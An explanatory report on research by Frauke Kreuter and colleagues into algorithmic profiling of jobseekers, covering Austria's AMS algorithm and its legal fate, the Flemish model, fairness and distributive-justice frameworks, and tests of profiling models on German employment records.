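# Frauke Kreuter on algorithmic profiling of jobseekers and the social impacts of automated decisions

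## How jobseekers are profiled, and the Austrian case

Jobseeker profiling means estimating, when a person registers as unemployed, how likely they are to stay out of work, so that the public employment service can target its support. This service registers unemployed people, administers benefits and assigns help such as training courses or wage subsidies. Caseworkers have long made such estimates by talking to people. Over the past three decades, several countries have added statistical models. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) lists Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden among those that have tested or used one. The usual aim is to prevent long-term unemployment, which German law defines as continuous unemployment of more than one year and which often brings poverty and poor health. Employment services also use profiling because their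 budgets are limited. Germany spent about €4 billion on labour market programmes in 2021, which was not enough to provide a course for everyone.

Frauke Kreuter, a survey methodologist at LMU Munich and the University of Maryland, has studied the social effects of such systems with Christoph Kern of LMU Munich, Ruben Bach of the University of Mannheim, Frederic Gerdon and others. Bach, Kern and Kreuter held the grant for FairADM, a project on fairness in automated decision-making (the use of computer predictions to assist or replace a human decision-maker). Gerdon led the group's research agenda. Kern led the test of profiling models on German records and the survey experiment on fairness. Kreuter co-authored all three.

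### From old records to a list of names

Profiling starts with people who registered as unemployed in earlier years and whose outcomes the employment service already knows. Analysts fit a model that links what the service knew about them on the first day (age, schooling, past jobs, past unemployment) to what happened afterwards. They then run the model on new registrations to give each episode of unemployment a risk score, the estimated probability that it will become long-term. The service applies a selection rule to these scores to decide who is eligible for support, for example the tenth of jobseekers with the highest scores or everyone in a middle band. Finally, a caseworker assigns the support, or the system does so automatically.

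Suppose 100 people register and 20 of them will still be out of work after a year. The model flags 25 people, 12 of whom become long-term unemployed. The 8 it misses are false negatives, and the 13 it flags who find work within the year are false positives. The model is right about 79 people out of 100, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 80.

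Which mistake is worse depends on how the employment service uses the flag. If flagged people get help, the false negatives lose out because the service fails to flag them, while false positives only cost money. False positives suffer if the service stops investing in the people it flags. Most countries aim support at people with high risk scores, but Austria planned a different approach.

### The Austrian model

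In 2016 the Austrian employment service, AMS, began developing a system officially named AMAS, though most Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) documented the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* for Synthesis Forschung, the firm that built it. The model predicts success rather than failure, defined in the short term as at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months and in the long term as at least 180 days within 24 months. There are 96 models in all, one for each combination of these two targets, four populations (people with complete records, young people, migrants, and people with fragmented careers) and twelve points in an unemployment episode.

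The two predictions sort people into three groups. The shares below are for people with complete records at the start of an episode. The middle group's shares are what remains after subtracting those of the other two groups.

| Group | Cut-off | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% chance of meeting the short-term target | 39% | 21% |
| Middle | Everyone else | 58% | 74% |
| Low | Less than 25% chance of meeting the long-term target | 3% | 5% |

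Holl and colleagues published one worked equation, a logistic regression for the short-term target. It adds up points for each characteristic and converts the sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reference person is a young Austrian man with at most compulsory schooling, a service job, steady past employment and a favourable local labour market. His sum is 0.10, which gives him a 52% chance. Being a woman lowers the sum by 0.14, which reduces the chance to 49% if everything else is the same. Being 50 or older subtracts 0.70 (35%), and a health impairment 0.67. Care duties subtract 0.15, but only for women, and citizenship of a non-EU country subtracts 0.05. Little employment in the past four years subtracts 0.74, an earlier episode of 180 days or more 0.80, and living in one of the worst regions up to 0.83. A woman aged 50 or older with a health impairment, but otherwise like the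 reference man, has a chance of about 20%.

AMS wanted to concentrate its spending on the middle group. According to Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, AMS reasoned that expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of the other two groups. People with high chances would find work anyway, and people with low chances would go to outside institutions for a different kind of care.

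### The dispute over who lands at the bottom

The minus sign in front of "female" in the short-term equation caused most of the public anger. It is weaker evidence that women lost out than it looks, because that equation decides only who enters the high group. A lower score keeps a woman in the middle group, where AMS meant to spend the money. Whether women lost out depends on the long-term models, whose coefficients Holl and colleagues did not print.

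Allhutter and colleagues argue more broadly that a model trained on data from a discriminatory labour market will predict lower chances of finding work for marginalised groups, so more of their members will be placed in the lowest-chance group and get less support. If they then fail to find work, their records become data for the next version of the model and appear to confirm its predictions. Unemployment also comes to look like a personal trait, because almost every input describes the jobseeker and AMS left out data on how employers recruit and hire, which it is allowed to collect.

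AMS had already answered much of this in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment signed by Herbert Buchinger, then chair of the board. Buchinger wrote that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the low one. The models subtract points from women at the start of most episodes but add them after long unemployment, because women who have been out of work for some time do better than comparable men.

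The published shares only partly fit that. At the start of an episode, women with complete records accounted for about 39% of cases and, going by the rounded figures, roughly half of the low group. But Buchinger was describing everyone then unemployed, and the low group grows over time, from 45% of those with complete records after 12 months to 65% after 24. Holl and colleagues do not break down these later figures by sex, so their table cannot show whether Buchinger was right. The evidence for other groups is clearer. Buchinger conceded in the letter that older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group, and 29% of people in Vienna with fragmented careers started there, against 4% of those with complete records.

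The two sides also disagreed about what the bottom group would get. Buchinger promised a choice between AMS offices and outside institutions, where support would be at least twice as intensive. He admitted that low chances might rule out some offers, but only for training and similar programmes, and said that earmarked budgets for women, older people and disabled people would limit this effect. This was a real concession, since critics were worried about access to training. The protection for women was also weakening. AMS had until then aimed to spend half of its programme money on women, but according to the letter, the share might drop below 50% under new instructions from the minister.

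AMS cited hit rates of 80% for the high group and 85% for the low group as evidence of the model's accuracy. Allhutter and colleagues object that a hit rate covers only the people placed in a group and leaves out those the model should have put there. They show that two models can share an 80% hit rate while one is right about 88% of people overall and the other about 76%. The high group took in 32% of some 440,000 episodes, so even at face value, its 20% error rate means about 28,000 false negatives, as defined above, in which the model predicted quick success, and the person was therefore due little support, but did not find enough work.

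AMS's final safeguard was the adviser, who could overrule the score. In a pilot comparison, advisers agreed with the algorithm in three out of four cases and were slightly more pessimistic in the rest, so AMS planned an extra check before an adviser could move anyone down to the low group. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers with short appointments would often overrule the score, and pointed to Poland, where caseworkers hardly ever changed the classification suggested by a similar system.

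### What the courts decided

AMS tested the system from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the authority reasoned that profiling creates new information about a person, so a statute has to authorise it expressly, and the law on the employment service did not. The authority also saw a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. It noted that only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and that some might simply adopt the score.

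The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that the existing statute was enough and that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. AMS still did not put the system into service, and in early 2023 the system was on hold because of the legal objections, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). On 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the 2020 ruling. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

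So the lower court had to look again at what advisers do. On 1 September 2025 it found that AMAS does not breach the GDPR, as Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for working conditions, reports. According to the news site PPC Land, the court reasoned that a personal interview preceded every assessment and that advisers had the training and authority to correct the computed value. Years before the ruling, Johannes Kopf had taken the same position on Article 22 in Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. He has been on the AMS board since 2006 and its chair since July 2024, according to the magazine News (2026). The ruling was of little use to him because AMS had already had to delete all AMAS data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* calls the project "definitively dead". Nobody found out how often advisers under time pressure would have overruled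 the score in regular service.

EU data protection law seems to allow other employment services to use a score if advisers actually weigh it, but may not allow it if they merely pass it on. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds separate duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. Whether this covers a tool that steers access to training courses is open to interpretation. The GDPR may also change, since the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, according to the newsletter of the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian authority that had issued the ban.

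### A test on Austrian records

Kern and three co-authors have since tested a reconstruction of the AMS model for young adults in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt the model from published coefficients and used survey responses, linked to administrative records, from 678 people under 25 who registered as jobseekers in Vienna between April and September 2014. AMS could not place under-25s in the low group, because they have a training guarantee. The test therefore covers only the division between the high and middle groups, and has no bearing on the dispute about the low group. Kreuter is not an author, but she and Kern supervised a master's thesis on related questions, *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market* (Szabo, 2022).

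On the 30% of cases held back for evaluation, the model classified 67% of people correctly. Only half of those it put in the high group met the short-term target, against 73% in the AMS documentation. It recognised 15% of the people who found work, so the other 85% would have been eligible for support they did not need. It wrongly placed 7% of those who did not find work in the high group. Because only about a third of the sample met the target, a rule that put everybody in the middle group would have been about as accurate. That comparison is less favourable to the model than Achterhold and colleagues' description of its performance as "mediocre at best".

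The gender result is the opposite of what the public controversy would suggest. In the young adults' model, being a woman *adds* 0.20. Young women in the sample did find work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference. It put women in the high group more often than men by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely to be put in that group, and so to miss out on support. The published rates imply that the model put only about 20 of some 200 test cases in the high group, so these gaps rest on very few people. Some respondents may also have had help from AMS in the meantime, so the outcomes do not show how they would have fared without it.

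Achterhold and colleagues also tried several corrections. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women cut the gap in who entered the high group from 19 points to 2, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%, a loss they call tolerable. But the share of correct predictions in the high group dropped from 50% to 38%, and this figure matters most to jobseekers who are classified as not needing help.

### False alarms in Flanders

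The model used by VDAB, the employment service in the Belgian region of Flanders, erred in the opposite direction. Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven examined this model, which predicts unemployment of more than six months, in *Using artificial intelligence to classify jobseekers* (2021). According to Kern and colleagues, it was more accurate than a simple rule, but its false alarms fell more disproportionately on migrants, disabled people and older people than the rule's did. Leaving sensitive characteristics out of the model did not prevent this, since work histories contain much of the same information. The disparity was largest when the service flagged only the highest scores. Where a flag brings extra help, such errors give these groups more support than they need, but under the Austrian plan the same errors could have denied them a training course.

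## A research agenda for the social effects of automated decisions

The effect of a wrong prediction on a jobseeker depends on how the employment service uses the prediction, as the contrast between Flanders and Austria suggests. Gerdon, Bach and colleagues (2022) built a research agenda on this point in *Social impacts of algorithmic decision-making*. They argue that a fair prediction does not guarantee a fair outcome, so researchers have to follow a decision from the records it is based on to its effects on society. Most earlier work came from computer scientists and dealt with the prediction model. Kreuter conceived the projects that led to the article and supervised Gerdon's (2024) dissertation, *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy*, which reprints it.

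The article divides the process into data generation, data preparation and analysis, and implementation. A hypothetical jobseeker, Marta, can illustrate all three stages. She is 52 and registers as unemployed after four years of caring for her father.

### What the records contain

Critics of the AMS algorithm pointed out that accurate records can still reflect discrimination. A model fitted to years in which employers turned down women like Marta may predict their job prospects accurately because it reproduces the effects of that discrimination.

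Records can also leave people out. Data from phones and websites under-represent people with few digital skills, who are often older or poorer, so a model fitted to these data may make most of its errors when a service applies it to them. Records may also measure the wrong thing. Gerdon and colleagues describe a health care model whose developers used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. Employment services face the same difficulty. For example, the short-term target of AMS did not distinguish a permanent job from one that ended on day 91.

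Survey researchers have long used reweighting to correct for people missing from their data. Suppose 70% of a service's clients register online and 30% at a counter, but the data for the model cover 900 online registrations and only 100 from the counter. Suppose also that 20% of the online group and 50% of the counter group become long-term unemployed. The raw data then give 180 + 50 = 230 cases in 1,000, or 23%. Reweighting multiplies each online record by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and each counter record by 0.3/0.1 = 3. The two groups now represent 700 and 300 people, which gives 140 + 150 = 290 cases in 1,000, the correct rate of 29%. If an analyst fits the model with these weights, errors about counter clients also count three times as much as they would without weighting.

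Reweighting works only if the service knows the make-up of all its clients, and if the counter clients in the data resemble those who are missing. If Marta went to the counter because she has no computer, and the 100 people in the data went there because they live next door, tripling their weight does little to improve her prediction. Gerdon and colleagues also point to a method by Kim, Kern, Kreuter and others (2022) that adjusts predictions after the model has been fitted. Reweighting cannot fix a badly chosen outcome, and even complete data from a discriminatory labour market would reflect that discrimination.

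### Choices in building the model

Developers then have to decide whether to code Marta's four years as care duties or as a gap in employment. Leaving out her sex may not help, as the Flemish model showed, and a single model that ignores group differences may fit some groups badly. A model can also treat women and older people well on average but still misjudge older women. Gerdon and colleagues question where the list of protected attributes should end, since education looks like personal merit but partly comes from one's parents.

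Developers must also choose among fairness measures, several of which conflict. The system's purpose should guide the choice, because it determines which mistakes do the most harm. To correct unfairness, developers can remove the links between sex and other inputs before fitting the model, penalise unequal treatment during fitting, or adjust the scores afterwards. If Marta's risk score is 0.58 and the cut-off for support is 0.60, almost any of these choices could move her above the cut-off.

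### What people do with a score

Marta's caseworker may follow a mistaken recommendation because it comes from a computer, which psychologists call automation bias. Or she may ignore a correct recommendation because she has seen the system fail before (algorithm aversion). Most of the field evidence that Gerdon and colleagues found comes from American courts. Cowgill (2018) found that defendants just above the cut-off between two risk categories spent one to four weeks longer in detention before trial than those just below it, although their scores were nearly the same. The effect was larger for Black defendants. So a category label can change a decision by itself, which puts someone with a score of 0.58 at a disadvantage. Other research found that judges relied less on the scores over time.

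Marta will react too, perhaps by searching less if the classification discourages her, or more if she thinks nobody else will help. One missed course matters little to society, but a service that applies the same rule to every woman with her history may widen the gap between women and men. If Marta is still out of work after a year, her record enters the data for the next model, the feedback loop that Allhutter and colleagues described for Austria.

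Gerdon and colleagues recommend studying such long-run effects with agent-based simulation, in which researchers simulate jobseekers, caseworkers and a model. The caseworkers weigh each of the model's recommendations against their own experience, and the jobseekers change their behaviour in response. The researchers repeat this for hundreds or thousands of rounds under different fairness rules. The results are only as accurate as the assumptions about behaviour, so field studies would have to come first.

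The article poses these questions for research:

| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| Data generation | How can survey methods correct data in which some groups are under-represented? Whom do automated systems cover, given unequal digital skills? |
| Preparation and analysis | How do a system's purpose, the explanations people receive and their own characteristics shape whether they find it fair? How can fairness checks go beyond equal error rates and serve the allocation principle that suits the case? What would a non-discriminatory outcome look like in a given field, side effects included? |
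| Implementation | How do people adapt before or after a decision, and which resources help them? When do deciders rely on a system? How do single decisions add up to inequality, and how can simulation show it? |

### Separating the prediction from the decision

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler et al., 2022) takes up the question about allocation principles. Matthias Kuppler and Kern did the main conceptual work, with Bach and Kreuter as co-authors. The paper separates two tasks that other research often merges. The prediction task is to estimate something the service cannot yet know, such as whether Marta would find work without support. The decision task is to choose who gets the support. The paper uses "fairness" only for predictions and "justice" only for decisions.

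Marta's risk score of 0.58 is an estimate about her next year and does not determine whether she should get a course. Many services treat a high risk as a reason to offer help, whereas AMS treated very poor chances as a reason to send people elsewhere. To decide which approach is right, a service needs more than better statistics. It needs a principle of distributive justice, a reasoned account of who should receive scarce goods.

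Kuppler and colleagues discuss four. Equality can mean a lottery, in which 100 applicants for 10 courses each have a 10% chance, or an attempt to even out how people fare afterwards. Desert rewards contribution, effort or sacrifice, and Marta's years of care might count. Need puts those who are worst off first, whether or not they are to blame. Efficiency sends the good to wherever it changes most. Suppose there are two places on a course for these invented jobseekers:

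| Jobseeker | Risk without the course | Risk with it | Chosen by need | Chosen by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Marta | 0.58 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas | 0.40 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Lena | 0.20 | 0.15 | No | No |

In 100 such groups, the efficient list would prevent 35 cases of long-term unemployment and the list by need would prevent 25, but the efficient list would leave out Ali, who is most in need. The efficient list also requires the third column, which an ordinary profiling model does not provide because it predicts who will stay out of work, not whom a course would help. AMS favoured the middle group because of the effects of such help, but its model did not estimate those effects for each person.

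Kuppler and colleagues' example shows how efficiency can conflict with equal outcomes. Three candidates would gain 2, 3 and 4 units from a good, and there is enough for two of them. The inequality figures in the article fit starting levels of 2, 4 and 1. The most efficient allocation gives the good to the second and third candidates, who end at 7 and 5 while the first stays at 2. Giving it to the first and third instead leaves everyone at 4 or 5, the most equal outcome, but the total gain is one unit smaller.

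The article does not rank the principles. Kreuter and her coauthors know of no universal argument for any one of them and expect agencies, politicians, jobseekers and the public to bargain over the choice. That is realistic, but it means a service that helps the worst-off and one that turns them away could both call their rule just, if each could defend it convincingly to the people affected.

For predictions, they propose error fairness, a standard under which a model's errors must not depend on any personal characteristic, whether or not the law protects it. A jobseeker cannot take her request for support to a competing agency, so a model that erred more often about left-handed people would create a new disadvantaged group. To test a model, analysts regress its errors on people's characteristics in new data. The R², the share of the variation in errors that those characteristics explain,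 should be close to zero.

Risk scores cannot meet the standard if it is taken literally, though. A score of 0.2 gives an error of 0.2 or −0.8, depending on the outcome, and a score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.6 or −0.4, so errors differ with people's characteristics even if every score is exactly right. A good model can achieve an average error of zero in every group, and the regression checks roughly that. It cannot check characteristics that nobody recorded, as Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge.

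### Where to correct for discrimination

A model can pass this test and still predict worse prospects for women because employers discriminate against them. Many fairness measures would classify such a model as unfair. Kuppler and colleagues accept this result. They argue that past discrimination does not make a prediction inaccurate, and that it should be corrected for in the decision. The earlier version of their article, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021), explains why. Suppose discrimination leaves 30% of women and 20% of men in long-term unemployment. If developers make the model flag equal shares of women and men, they hide this difference, and a service that wants to help according to need will give women too few places.

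The reply is convincing where a high risk score leads to support. It is weaker where a service withholds support from people with poor chances, because an accurate model then steers victims of discrimination away from help unless someone intervenes. The argument in the 2021 version depends on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker", and the Austrian case shows how much that benevolence matters. AMS planned to make a correction at the decision stage through earmarked budgets, which outsiders could see and debate more easily than an adjustment inside a model. But a minister's instructions had put the women's share in doubt before the system could go into regular service.

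*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* also separates the two tasks but questions whether fairness is a property of a prediction model, since the same prediction can lead to different decisions. This criticism is less damaging to Kuppler and colleagues' account, because they allow readers to reject error fairness and still accept the account of justice.

A more basic doubt is whether to seek justice through data at all. In *Precision justice*, Boenig-Liptsin (2025) uses the dispute over the model that calculated British exam grades during the pandemic to trace the hope that risk assessment can produce a just distribution. Kuppler and colleagues start from a fixed number of places. They concede that this scarcity can be artificial, but their method only ranks people for existing places and cannot show whether a government should pay for more. In *A social science agenda for studying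 the impacts of algorithmic decision-making*, Gerdon and Kreuter (2023) accept that involving social scientists does not justify automating decisions that no algorithm should make alone, but they do not name those decisions.

### What later research covers

Researchers have since studied some of the steps more than others. The group has surveyed the public on fairness, but much of the attention has gone to the model, in the Viennese test by Achterhold and colleagues and in the group's own work on German records. Even here, Gallagher and Griffin (2023) judge in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed* that very little is known about how the systems in use work.

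*Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services*, a conference draft by Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang (2024), brings together nine studies of tools used in employment offices in European countries. Employment services introduced these tools largely to save time, but the studies found that the tools added to the administrative burden. How much caseworkers used the tools depended strongly on whether they accepted them. The tools also changed how much discretion caseworkers had and which skills they developed. Jobseekers without digital skills had trouble reaching online services, so the digital divide that Gerdon and colleagues describe in the data can also keep people from the service itself.

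The review also found that profiling can help by making the grounds of a decision more visible. People need to know those grounds to contest the decision, but whether they learn them depends on the system's design. In the Dutch system, jobseekers fill in an online questionnaire used to estimate their chance of finding work within 12 months, but only caseworkers see the result. Sweden's employment service chose an opaque machine-learning model over a statistical one that was almost as accurate and much easier to explain.

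Sirman-Winkler and colleagues focused on qualitative studies, which can show why a caseworker ignores a score but cannot measure how often this happens or how it affects jobseekers' later employment. Neither these studies nor the Viennese test followed a model through several rounds of retraining, so the feedback that Gerdon and colleagues fear is plausible but unmeasured. It is also unclear whether jobseekers fare better with profiling than with a caseworker's judgement alone. Gerdon and Kreuter call for that comparison and note that it may require experiments. The Austrian pilot did not provide it. AMS recorded how often advisers agreed with the algorithm, but this does not show who was right when they disagreed.

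## Testing profiling models on German employment records

German employment offices make little use of statistical profiling. Caseworkers estimate how long a newly registered person will stay out of work, although the Federal Employment Agency has discussed a more data-driven method since the early 2000s. Even *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which uses German records up to 2021, evaluates a system it describes as hypothetical. Kreuter and three co-authors built such a system from old records to find out what it would do, and wrote two papers about it. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) examines whether different models pick the same people. The other, by Kern and colleagues, examines how the choice of model and selection rule affects women and people without German citizenship.

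### The data, the models and the rules

Both papers use a 2% random sample of German labour market records. The records cover about 80% of the labour force and leave out civil servants and the self-employed. The sample contains 303,724 people who were unemployed at least once between 2010 and 2016. They had 643,690 episodes of unemployment, 15.2% of which became long-term. An episode can end because someone found a job or because they stopped contacting the employment office, so some short episodes did not end in a job.

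The models draw on 157 predictors, all of them known when the person registers. They include age, schooling, time spent in earlier jobs and on benefits, and the wage and industry of the last job. The researchers compared four types of model:

- Logistic regression adds up points for each characteristic, as the Austrian model did.
- Penalised logistic regression does the same but shrinks the points, so that weak predictors count for less.
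- A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a different random draw of the data.
- Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Kern and colleagues fitted the models to 20,000 episodes for each year from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on all 89,710 episodes that began in 2016. They also ran the test on data from a year earlier, with similar results.

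The papers use three selection rules between them. Two select the 10% or the 25% of episodes with the highest scores. The third selects the middle 50%, based on the idea behind the Austrian plan to spend money on people with medium chances, although AMS used fixed cut-offs and predicted a different outcome.

### What a longer list finds

Gradient boosting was the most accurate of the four models. Of the 89,710 unemployment episodes in 2016, 11,508 became long-term. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Kern and colleagues report for the model that excludes gender and nationality.

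| | Top 10% | Top 25% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes flagged | 8,970 | 22,430 | +13,460 |
| Long-term cases found | 3,350 | 6,630 | +3,280 |
| False alarms | 5,620 | 15,800 | +10,180 |
| Long-term cases missed | 8,160 | 4,880 | −3,280 |

With the shorter list, the model finds 29.1% of the long-term cases, and 37.4% of its flags are correct. The longer list raises the share of cases found to 57.6% but lowers the share of correct flags to 29.6%, adding about three false alarms for each additional case found. That may be worthwhile if a flag leads to an extra appointment, but may not be if it leads to a six-month course.

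The model is clearly better than chance, because a random list would contain 12.8% long-term cases. But it still misses many people at risk, partly because even a perfect model could find only 78% of the cases with 8,970 flags. As in the earlier example of 100 jobseekers, overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the model. The top-10% rule is right for 84.7% of episodes, whereas flagging nobody would be right for 87.2%.

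A better way to compare models is by how often they give a randomly chosen long-term case a higher score than a randomly chosen short one. This measure is called the area under the ROC curve, and guessing gives 0.5. Gradient boosting reached 0.770, the random forest 0.764, penalised regression 0.760 and plain logistic regression 0.700. The first three are so close that an employment service might reasonably choose penalised regression, which is easier to explain to a jobseeker than the other two.

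### Similar accuracy, different people

Choosing among models of similar accuracy still changes who gets help. Bach and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of episodes on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Because both lists have the same length, the share of each list that also appears on the other is 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. The random forest and gradient boosting produced the most similar lists. Under the top-10% rule, their similarity was 65.1%, so they shared about 79% of their episodes. About 1,900 of the 8,970 episodes on each list were missing from the other, although the two models' rates of correct flags differed by less than one percentage point. Under the top-25% rule, the similarity rose to 81.4%, which means they shared about 90% of their episodes. The two regressions, which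 differ only in the penalty, had similarities of 54.4% and 53.9% under the two rules and shared about 70% of their episodes under each.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because people near the cut-off have almost the same score, so a tiny change in the model will swap one for another. But the lists also differed in the kinds of people they included. Under the top-10% rule, plain logistic regression tended to pick older jobseekers. Penalised regression picked people who were younger and had earned less in their last job than those picked by the tree-based models. Gradient boosting picked people with more time in employment than the random forest did.

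The models also relied on different information. Bach and colleagues measured each predictor's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much accuracy fell. Age mattered most in both tree-based models, but in the regressions the length of earlier jobs and benefit claims mattered more than age by itself. An employment service that adopts a model to limit its caseworkers' discretion therefore gives some of that discretion to the developer, and jobseekers are unlikely to learn of this unless the service documents the alternatives it rejected.

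### Who is selected under each rule

Kern and colleagues used several measures of fairness. The statistical parity difference compares how often a rule selects members of two groups:

P(selected | group) − P(selected | comparison group)

The false negative rate difference looks only at people who did become long-term unemployed, and compares how often the rule missed them:

P(not selected | long-term, group) − P(not selected | long-term, comparison group)

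A positive parity difference means that the group is selected more often, and a positive false negative difference that its long-term cases are overlooked more often. The published paper shows both only in graphs, but an earlier version, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (2021), prints the parity differences for 2016. Combined with each group's share of episodes, they imply these approximate selection rates for gradient boosting:

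| | Became long-term | Top 10% | Top 25% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 13% | 11% | 27% | 45% |
| Non-Germans | 11% | 5% | 15% | 68% |
| Non-German men | 9% | 3% | 10% | 72% |
| Women | 13% | 12% | 29% | 48% |
| Men | 12% | 9% | 22% | 51% |

Non-Germans became long-term unemployed slightly less often than Germans, which partly justifies selecting them less often under the high-risk rules. But the gap in selection is much larger than the gap in outcomes. Kern and colleagues found that the high-risk rules also missed a larger share of the non-Germans who did become long-term unemployed, especially the men. The middle rule instead missed a larger share of the Germans who did so. Education accounts for part of the parity gap. Among people with a high school diploma, the gap was 7 points instead of 12 under the top-25% rule, and 19 instead of 23 under the middle rule.

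The reversal occurs because non-Germans' scores bunched in the middle. Only about one in six non-Germans was in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with more than one in four Germans, and few non-Germans were in the highest quarter. Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 14 who will become long-term unemployed. In group A, 20 people have a score of 0.50 and 80 have a score of 0.05. In group B, everyone has a score of 0.14. Each score equals the share of people with that score who will become long-term unemployed. A rule that selects scores above 0.40 finds 10 of the 14 cases in group A and none in group B. A rule that selects scores between 0.10 and 0.40 selects everyone in group B and no one in group A.

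Kern and colleagues attribute the parity gaps to systematic prediction error. That may not be the cause, because, as the example shows, a false negative gap can appear even when scores are right on average in both groups. Neither paper reports whether Germans and non-Germans with the same score became long-term unemployed equally often, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

One plausible reason non-Germans' scores bunch together is that many had short records in Germany, though the papers do not test this. A model that relies on past jobs and benefit claims has little information about someone who arrived recently. The share of episodes from non-German men also rose from 3.7% in 2010 to 12.4% in 2016, so the models learned mostly from years in which there were few of them.

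Differences between women and men were smaller because their outcomes were nearly the same, and the models predicted them about equally well. Still, under the top-25% rule, gradient boosting flagged women more often than men by seven percentage points, when the true difference was one point. This would favour women, since flagged jobseekers receive support in this system. None of the 157 predictors records children or care duties, so the test cannot show how the models would treat mothers.

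Giving the models gender and nationality made almost no difference to accuracy. Gradient boosting's score on the ROC measure rose from 0.770 to 0.771, and the share of long-term cases it found under the top-10% rule rose from 29.1% to 29.3%. Gender adds little because men and women had similar outcomes, and nationality adds little because work histories already reflect much of it, as in Flanders. The gaps in the table come from a model trained without either attribute. Training only on the most recent year, in the hope that it contained less discrimination, also changed little.

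The choice of model mattered more. Under the top-25% rule, plain logistic regression selected non-Germans and Germans at almost the same rate, with a gap of one point in favour of non-Germans. But it was the least accurate of the four models, and its accuracy fell most for vulnerable groups, so its nearly equal selection rates do not mean that it selected the right people.

### Comparing rules of different sizes

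The middle rule selects a high share of non-Germans partly because it selects half of all jobseekers, so the make-up of each list is a fairer comparison. Non-Germans accounted for 20.5% of all episodes and 17.7% of long-term ones in 2016. The selection rates above imply that they would make up about 11% of the top-10% list, 13% of the top-25% list and 28% of the middle list. They would still go from underrepresented on the top lists to overrepresented on the middle one, but the change is smaller than the jump in their selection rate from 15% to 68% suggests.

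At most 11% of the episodes on the middle list were long-term cases, compared with the 13% expected on a random list. The top quarter of scores contained 57.6% of all long-term cases, which left at most 4,880 for the 44,855 episodes in the middle half. The middle rule makes sense only if support helps people at medium risk more, which cannot be determined from these records.

List size also affects Kern and colleagues' third measure, consistency, which asks whether similar people get the same result:

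1 − (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − ȳᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is 1 if the rule selects episode i and 0 otherwise, and ȳᵢ is the average result for the five most similar episodes. In 2016, gradient boosting scored 0.93 under the top-10% rule, 0.89 under the top-25% rule and 0.77 under the middle rule. Kern and colleagues conclude that targeting medium risks makes similar jobseekers more likely to be treated differently.

Part of that drop comes from the size of the lists. If a service picked a share p of people at random, the expected consistency would be 1 − 2p(1 − p). That is 0.82 for a 10% list, because most people and most of their neighbours are not on it, but only 0.625 for a 25% list and 0.50 for a 50% list. Gradient boosting achieved about 61%, 71% and 54% of the possible improvement over chance, respectively. On this measure, the top-25% rule replaces the top-10% rule in first place. The middle rule still comes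 last, as expected for a rule with two cut-offs instead of one, but the differences are too small to be a strong argument against targeting medium risks.

### Limits of the German test

The records do not contain the caseworkers' estimates, so the papers cannot show whether a model would do better or worse than current practice. Until 2017 German caseworkers sorted people into six profiles, three of them for people expected to take more than 12 months to find work. Studies in other countries found that statistical models predicted long-term unemployment better than caseworkers did, and the researchers expect the same for Germany. That is a reasonable guess about average accuracy, but average accuracy is little guide to whether caseworkers overlook non-German men as often as the models do.

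Gender and nationality are also coded crudely, with two values each. Kern and colleagues sometimes write "foreign-born" where the data record citizenship, which classes a naturalised immigrant as German and someone born in Germany with a Turkish passport as non-German. The records contain too little social detail to examine many other groups, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on possible bias.

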